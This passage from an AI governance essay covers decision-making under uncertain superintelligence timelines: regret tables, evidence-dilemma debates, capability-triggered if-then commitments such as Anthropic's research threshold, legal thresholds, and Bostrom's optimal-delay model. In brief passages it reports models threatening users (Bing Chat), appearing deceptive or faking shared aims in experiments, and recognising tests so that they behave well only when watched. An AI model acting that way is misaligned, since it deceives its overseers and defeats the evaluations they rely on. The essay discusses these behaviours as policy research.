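which requires p to be below about 5%. The dispute over whether p is 22% or 66% no longer affects the choice. This argument does assume that the mixed plan would prevent the catastrophe. If it would only make the catastrophe slightly less likely, its own early score would be far below zero too, and the case for it would be much weaker.

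The precautionary principle also gives no clear answer when every option could cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strict versions of it forbid both action and inaction. Emergency powers over AI might prevent a takeover by machines, but a government could misuse those powers. Delaying AI would also delay any medicines it might discover.

Lempert and Myles Collins compared several of these approaches in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Response* (2007). In their simulation, a town could profit from polluting a lake, but pollution above an unknown threshold would permanently ruin the water. They tested three versions of robustness: giving up some of the best-case result to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. The robust strategies were most useful when the uncertainty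 was deep and there were many policies to choose from. A planner with only one workable option for 2027 gains little from a more sophisticated decision rule.

### What "we don't know" does and doesn't excuse

Ord warns that a minister who hears "we don't know" may take it as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. In the interview he compares this to a town near a volcano that some experts think could erupt within a year, while others think it will take ten years or more. The mayor has to prepare for both possibilities instead of carrying on as usual. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the time if the eruption comes late.

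In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues against another common response, waiting until the experts agree. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

The regret table shows when waiting is worthwhile. At a 50% chance of early arrival, the mixed plan is best, with an expected score of 15.5. If the government could learn the date before choosing, it would pick the crash programme for early arrival and slow institution-building for late arrival, with an expected score of

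0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20.

Knowing the date is therefore worth up to 4.5 units. If waiting loses 1 unit, it is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the date in time is greater than 1 in 4.5, or about 22%.

Ord may be too pessimistic about learning anything beforehand. METR's report changed many forecasts before anybody had announced a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), although one may arrive only a year after the report. A government that wants to wait should be able to name the specific evidence it is waiting for, rather than just "more research", and say when it expects to have it and what it would then do differently.

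### The best case for waiting

There can be better reasons to wait than convenience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. AI changes from month to month, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect, and companies keep much of it private. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The newer warning about entrenchment is more serious, because an entrenched rule can make a better one harder to adopt, whereas an unnecessary rule mostly wastes effort.

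For example, several governments chose to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A model below the threshold could therefore become more dangerous than legislators had expected. Changing the threshold may require new legislation, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep the old rule.

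Casper and colleagues quote several people who make this case. Seventeen academics argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted to see what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems before governments write new rules.

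Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but the company never published a report explaining why. A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

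They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not refute the argument for waiting. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas much of the case that superintelligence is dangerous still depends on theory and laboratory tests.

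Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document how they would shut a system down. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and do less damage if they turn out to be mistaken. Of the fifteen process measures they list, the EU had fully adopted nine by their count in February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each.

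They concede that paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people. California's experience partly supports this. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discussed the evidence dilemma, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These process rules came about a year after the veto, a delay that was tolerable only because superintelligence did not arrive in the meantime.

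Process rules are still only a partial answer, because a register of models doesn't give governments the power to stop one. Governments also need a way to impose stricter rules once the evidence appears, such as obligations that take effect when a model's measured ability reaches a set level.

### Check a plan from both sides

Mowshowitz suggests a check that requires no probabilities. A plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. For longer-term planning, the check is whether the plan fails if superintelligence comes next year or if nothing dramatic happens for fifteen years.

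| Plan | Superintelligence comes next year | Nothing dramatic for fifteen years | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on a future treaty | Fails, because there is no treaty yet | Passes if the treaty gets finished | Prepare emergency orders under existing law |
| Spend all the money by the end of 2028 | Passes if the money buys work that helps at once | Fails, because nothing is left | Keep part of it in reserve |
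| Warn the public that AI will take over in 2027 | May win attention in time | Fails, because people stop listening | State a range of dates and their probabilities |
| Pass a detailed law about today's models | Fails if most duties start later | Fails if nobody can update it | Start emergency powers at once and let an agency revise the rest |

A plan "fails" if it would leave people no better off than having no plan. Theaim can't be to guarantee a good outcome, because Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Even the lower standard is hard to meet, because a measure meant to last fifteen years needs staff, money and political support long after the first alarm has faded.

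The check applies to the combined plan of a government, a funder or a whole field. It would rule out useful specialists if it were applied to individuals. An engineer who monitors this year's models may have nothing to offer if superintelligence arrives in 2041, and a student starting a doctorate may not be ready to help if it arrives next year. But a government that supports both is better prepared than one that asks everybody to do a little of each.

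## Tie obligations to measured capability instead of dates

A rule that takes effect on a fixed date may arrive too late or years too early. Lawmakers and companies can avoid guessing the date by writing rules of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave this idea its standard form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The paper presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for AI that could help people launch cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Its version includes a promise to delay a model if Y isn't ready.

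People who disagree about dates can still agree on a rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which would extend the idea to countries, cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Someone who believes that should expect the specified capability to be decades away, so they give up little by agreeing to the rule now. They might still worry that a badly chosen threshold would apply to harmless models.

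### The parts of the rule

The threshold is the level of ability that triggers an obligation. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

The next step is to test whether a model has reached that level. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began in 2023 by specifying tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. An argument can use more evidence than a fixed test, but outsiders find it harder to tell when a company's argument is inadequate.

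The safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set it at a sixfold increase in effective compute. To see how long that lasts, take an example from the current policy, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. A sixfold increase then takes

log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same margin lasts five months. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024 because nobody could predict precisely how large it should be.

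The obligation is whatever must be in place once a model reaches the threshold, such as stronger security or a halt to training. Somebody also has to decide whether the model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve only when the company's case rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

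### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard these parts are to get right. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

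- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

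Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, not doubling researchers' productivity, which would be a much lower bar. The February 2026 version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic clarified it in April.

In July the company revised the definition again. Suppose AI keeps progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before. That makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it would be a poor test of whether people still understand the research, since AI could be doing most of the work in this example. Anthropic covers the risk of sabotage by its models under a separate threshold.

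The company's public position changed quickly in 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the changes through its risk report, the technical report on a new model and successive drafts of its share prospectus:

| Date | Statement about the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed an earlier version of it, but ruling this out is increasingly difficult and subjective |
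| August | AI is speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

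The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

### Late recognition and private evidence

The August statement came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had become less confident that it was still below the threshold. Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version of the report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

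METR reviewed the private version and agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The phrase "less than 2" was accurate but less informative to the public than "about 2" would have been. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic had crossed it by then, it took nearly four months to recognise this.

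When the evidence is this close to the threshold, the result depends on what the company has to prove. METR's later estimate, based on newer data, was a speed-up of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. On that evidence, a company that must show its speed-up is below 2 would fail, but one that must act only after showing its speed-up is above 2 could carry on. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to argue that its models were far enough below a threshold, whereas under its current policy the research threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is.

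Benchmarks also lag, because the research behind a new model is months old by the time its scores show that progress has sped up. The company has more useful evidence internally, such as forecasts for models still in training. METR could not publish those forecasts because Anthropic redacted them, so the public knows the company's conclusion of 10 November but not much of the evidence behind it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the conclusion in Anthropic's newsroom. Liability for misleading investors in a prospectus may have been a stronger reason for candour than the company's voluntary safety policy.

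Outside review helps if the reviewers are free to publish. Anthropic now requires a full external review, by reviewers with no financial interest in the company, whenever a risk report covers models past the research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Earlier arrangements were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. Legislators could then check the company's judgement without giving its research methods to rivals, provided they kept the material secret.

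### When the obligation becomes expensive

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept its own risks acceptable, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in its rewritten policy of 24 February and presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

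The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Past the research threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI systems check the logs for suspicious behaviour, assess alignment, and publish risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

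Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that not even leading states or its own chief executive could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. This would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards on its own.

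Anthropic still promises to delay AI development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and also the one where a delay by one company would achieve least. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

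Smaller changes can weaken an obligation too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time. Anthropic said it made the change because the dangers at that level came mostly from users getting around safeguards, and because few employees could steal a model. This may be correct, but a company that revises its rules just before they apply gives people reason to doubt its other rules.

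*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a check on people who grow used to warning signs. They should ask what commitments they would have written in 2020, and then do what those commitments would have required. One plausible trigger would have been AI that appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this in experiments, and no company has paused. The check is useful, but some old triggers were too crude. Anthropic, for example, once planned to require stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. It later decided that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and used it as a reason for further testing instead.

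### When capability outruns the safeguard

A company can recognise the threshold promptly, judge itself honestly and keep its promise, and still run out of time. Suppose Y takes d months to build. The warning comes W months before the dangerous level at the old pace of progress, the pace is now a times as fast, and the company takes ℓ months to notice the warning. The gap without Y is

gap = d + ℓ − W / a.

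With d = 12, W = 12 and no delay in noticing, there is no gap at the old pace. If the pace doubles, the warning comes six months ahead, leaving a six-month gap. The table also includes a four-month delay in noticing, which is roughly how late Anthropic would have been if it crossed its threshold by mid-July.

| Pace compared with before | Real warning | Gap if noticed at once | Gap if noticed four months late | Warning needed at the old pace to close the second gap |
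|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 12 months | None | 4 months | 16 months |
| 1.5× | 8 months | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| 2× | 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 32 months |
| 3× | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 48 months |

The table is based on a constant pace after the warning. If the pace has already doubled and is on course to double again within a year, the real warning shrinks from six months to about five.

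Margins measured in months are a particular problem when a threshold is defined by the speed of progress. Once a company finds that its research has doubled in pace, every other margin it set in months of ordinary progress will last only half as long, so it should recalculate them all as soon as it crosses the threshold.

Starting early is the simplest remedy. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who take part in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months and ahead of its January target. Five weeks later, the company announced that it had met the research threshold. If it had started only then and taken just as long, it would have finished in late June 2027. This goal was fairly narrow, focused on chemical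 and biological weapons. The security work needed to stop the most capable states could take years.

If Y is still not ready, the company can either wait for it or continue without it. Karnofsky's formula commits the company in advance to delay. Without that promise, an if-then commitment becomes a plan to build Y as soon as possible, and if Y is six months late, the company goes without its protection for six months. A company can also choose an obligation it can meet quickly, such as a waiting period before it uses a new model for research or a cap on research computing, to cover the time until the slower safeguards are ready.

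### Observed or expected capability

Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on progress that it either observes or expects. The case for acting on expected progress is that observations come late. Zinner argues that a company that waits for benchmark results may make its safety decision after the work that decision was supposed to govern. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a company that starts building it only after observing the danger will be without it for a year.

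People who prefer observed capability can argue that outsiders can check a measurement but have to trust a forecast. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 reflected similar reasoning. Forecasts also give companies more room to choose a convenient answer. A careless company could keep predicting that the danger is further off, and one that wanted to impress investors could exaggerate its progress. After a false alarm, people may also ignore the next warning.

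In Anthropic's case, the two approaches may not differ much. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold, based on progress over the previous year. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later based on its expectations, though it said it was still assessing the data. Observation alone can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the definition also requires a judgement about whether progress will accelerate further. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which will make purely observational triggers less reliable.

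Whether a rule should be triggered by a forecast or a measurement should depend on what the rule requires. If the loss from being caught without Y would be ten times the expense of preparing it, preparation is worth starting once the chance of reaching X before Y could be ready exceeds 10%. A forecast is good enough for that decision, and starting too early wastes little. Shutting down a product or halting a company's research costs far more, so it is reasonable to ask for measurements, or at least a forecast that an outside reviewer has checked. Anthropic's policy mentions possible earlier thresholds that would be easier to measure and carry lighter obligations. The company had already done something similar by promising sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold.

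### Putting thresholds into law

Companies can rewrite voluntary policies whenever they like, and a law can make that harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for meeting legal requirements, so the law doesn't automatically bind it to everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

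The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which it presumes are highly capable. The operations are easy to count before anyone has tested the model. Because a model below the threshold can still be dangerous, the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law and apply the duties to individual models below it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to test models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw models from the market, and impose fines.

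A code of practice that companies can use to comply with the Act goes further: developers who sign it define risk levels by capability, include a safety margin and estimate when their models will pass the next level. The Act's main weakness is that it mostly covers models that companies put on the European market. It may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is where dramatic acceleration would begin.

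Hashim and colleagues compared three American bills in December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but by then the company may have used it for research for months. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, it is the closest to a legal version of Anthropic's threshold, and it would deal with the private evidence better than published reports can. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

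Lawmakers can also set a date for reviewing a law or make it expire. The EU Act requires a general review by August 2029 and every four years after that. If progress doubled in speed, four years would bring as much of it as eight did before, so reviews this far apart are useful mainly for correcting mistakes whose harm builds slowly. An expiry clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but if they can't agree, the protection lapses. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended that way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

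Giving a regulator the power to tighten the rules is faster. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without each country ratifying the change. Its original target was a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries. An AI law could similarly let the regulator lower a threshold or add a safeguard at once, but require it to publish its reasons and observe a waiting period before relaxing either. In the United States, Congress would have to state this power explicitly, because in 2024 the courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

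## Work out how much delay is worth having

A company or government that can delay superintelligence has to decide for how long. Waiting gives researchers time to make a catastrophe less likely. Meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure, and other dangers such as nuclear war remain.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates the best delay if only the interests of people alive now count. On this "person-affecting" view, human extinction is bad because it kills everyone living, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom adopted the view to see what follows from it, and left an analysis that includes future people for later work.

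### Launch now or never

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for severe heart disease, because a patient who refuses the surgery will probably die of the disease. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe.

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

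(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This figure depends on how much life a success would add and who would get it. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why everybody should expect to receive the treatment. If only 1% of people got it and the rest still had 40 years left, the average remaining life would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 25%.

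### When waiting pays

People could also launch later, when the risk is lower. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, m1 the rate after a successful launch, and p the current risk that a launch would kill everyone. Safety research reduces p at a proportional rate λ. If λ is 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth of its current level each year.

A successful launch gives each survivor 1/m1 years of life. For each small unit of time, waiting has three effects on life expectancy:

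- The launch becomes safer, which adds λp × 1/m1.
- People live through the wait itself, which adds 1.
- Some people die before the launch, which subtracts m0 × (1 − p) × 1/m1.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

λp + m1 > m0(1 − p),

or, after rearranging,

p > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ).

People should launch when the risk has fallen to the level on the right. If the risk starts at p0, it is p0 × e^(−λt) after t years, so the best wait is

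t = (1/λ) × ln[p0(m0 + λ) / (m0 − m1)].

This is the formula in the paper's first appendix. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

| Rate of safety progress (λ, per year) | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | None |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years |
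| 0.08 | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little. At a λ of 0.02, a year's wait lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point, but 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch at the start of it. If safety improves very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that reducing it further saves fewer people than die during the extra wait.

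Even with the best delay, at a λ of 0.1, about 21% of the people now alive die before the launch, and the rest then face a 19% chance of being killed by it. Life expectancy, averaged over everyone now alive, is still 899 years, compared with 700 if the launch happens immediately.

Nobody knows λ, so it also matters how many years of life a wrong guess would lose. Waiting 9.5 years when λ is really 0.02 lowers life expectancy from 700 years to 656, while launching immediately when λ is really 0.1 lowers it by 199 years. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting is better as long as the chance that λ is 0.1 exceeds 18%. At a starting risk of 50%, uncertainty about safety research is therefore a reason to wait. At a starting risk of 10%, the best wait is zero for either rate.

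### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds other things that people care about. The table shows the best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year (a λ of about 0.105). Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
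| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety never improved, the break-even risk would drop from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

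The better life after launch would be, the shorter the wait should be, since each year of delay postpones it. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so even if it were infinitely good, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should still wait about 3.6 years. A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. When life after launch is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% lengthens the wait at a 50% risk from 11.3 years to 12.5. When it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 6.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

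Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which x years of life, adjusted for discounting and quality, have a value proportional to x^(1 − γ). With a higher γ, extra years add less to a life that is already long. Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics. Someone with that γ would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 2.6 times as much life as they now expect. Many people would surely refuse, which implies that their γ is higher and their best wait is longer.

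### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

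In one of the paper's scenarios, the system is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. The risk falls by 5% a year over those five years, to 39%. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, to 27%, and then at 25% a year for another year, to 20%. After that, progress slows to 5% a year and later to 2%. With the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as before, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when the fast progress does.

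If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best choice in this scenario would be to skip all five years and still pause for 1.3 years afterwards. The launch would carry a 26% risk instead of 20%, but would happen five years earlier. At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying would no longer be worthwhile.

Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause before using it at full scale. The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. AI has so far done badly on research that is hard to check, such as designing new evaluations, so it may help less with safety than he hopes. The pause is also longer than any developer's current lead over rivals, which Bostrom puts at a few months. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and says the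 models do not support any particular policy on their own.

Medical advances could make a longer pause worthwhile. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as the system existed but before its launch, the best pause in this scenario would be 6.3 years. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would greatly change the results. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

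### Launch on evidence instead of a date

People could also let the length of the pause depend on what they learn. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first exists, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

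These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at detecting smaller differences in risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time, so the first is 18 times as likely to pass. But a system with a 20% risk still passes 80% of the time, so a single pass barely helps researchers distinguish it from the 10% system.

In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can launch a system sooner if it keeps passing. Both results assume that a dangerous system fails tests as often as it should. The International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly recognise tests, which is a reason to doubt this assumption, since a dangerous system that behaves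 well only when tested would pass too often.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live, which changes how long they should want to wait. In the basic model, with a 50% risk and a λ of 0.1, someone with 10 years left should want to wait less than a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

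Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off would shorten the best delay. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so giving more weight to the poor has the same effect as giving more weight to the old.

The main exception is the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from further years. If that were true, the old would have little to gain or lose, the young would have a stronger case for caution, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks this idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people value more time even in poor health.

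### Is this a deal people would accept?

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One commenter applied this reading to the go/no-go model, in which a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years scores the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would find the first plan monstrous, but the launch is worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the first plan leaves survivors who could rebuild. The commenter added that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk.

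Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently: actively killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, and a plan that kills some people and saves others leaves them with very unequal lives. The point about inequality is fair, but the first is weaker because launching a system that may kill everyone is also an act. The comparison doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it does show that average life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks people may impose on one another.

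Other commenters objected that people want more than a long life. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a longer delay, but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, and the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better, and accepted that a wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis he had not done.

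The model also treats extinction as the worst outcome. A commenter pointed out that a small group could control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk and would favour waiting if delay made them less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's argument more broadly in *Full speed ahead!* He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means attracting attention with a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches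 superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent.

Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still work out the odds to inform it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's main point, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a launch risks the lives of people who said no. If consent is necessary, the time needed to obtain it sets a minimum delay, however fast safety research goes.

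The basic model doesn't lead to endless delay. Another commenter worried that it would, since the average person will still have decades left next year and the year after. But the rule depends on the current level of risk, so someone who should wait three years today should wait two years when they repeat the calculation next year.

### When there is no launch day

Bostrom concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He expects the main lessons to carry over. That is less certain for the advice to hurry first and pause later, because companies already use their newest models internally to build the next ones. If these systems can cause a catastrophe before any public release, the hurried phase before the pause is dangerous too.

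*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models danger that arises throughout development. It separates "step hazard", which comes from making systems more capable, from "state hazard", which comes from systems that already exist. A pause in development stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. A short pause is worth taking if the research done during it reduces the danger still ahead by more than the state hazard adds during the pause.

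Suppose, using invented figures, that the rest of development carries a 20% risk, that pausing for a month of research would cut that risk by a thirtieth, and that existing systems carry a 0.2% risk each month. The pause is worthwhile because it removes about 0.67 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2. If the rest of development carried only a 5% risk, the same pause would remove about 0.17 points and still add 0.2, so it would not be worthwhile.

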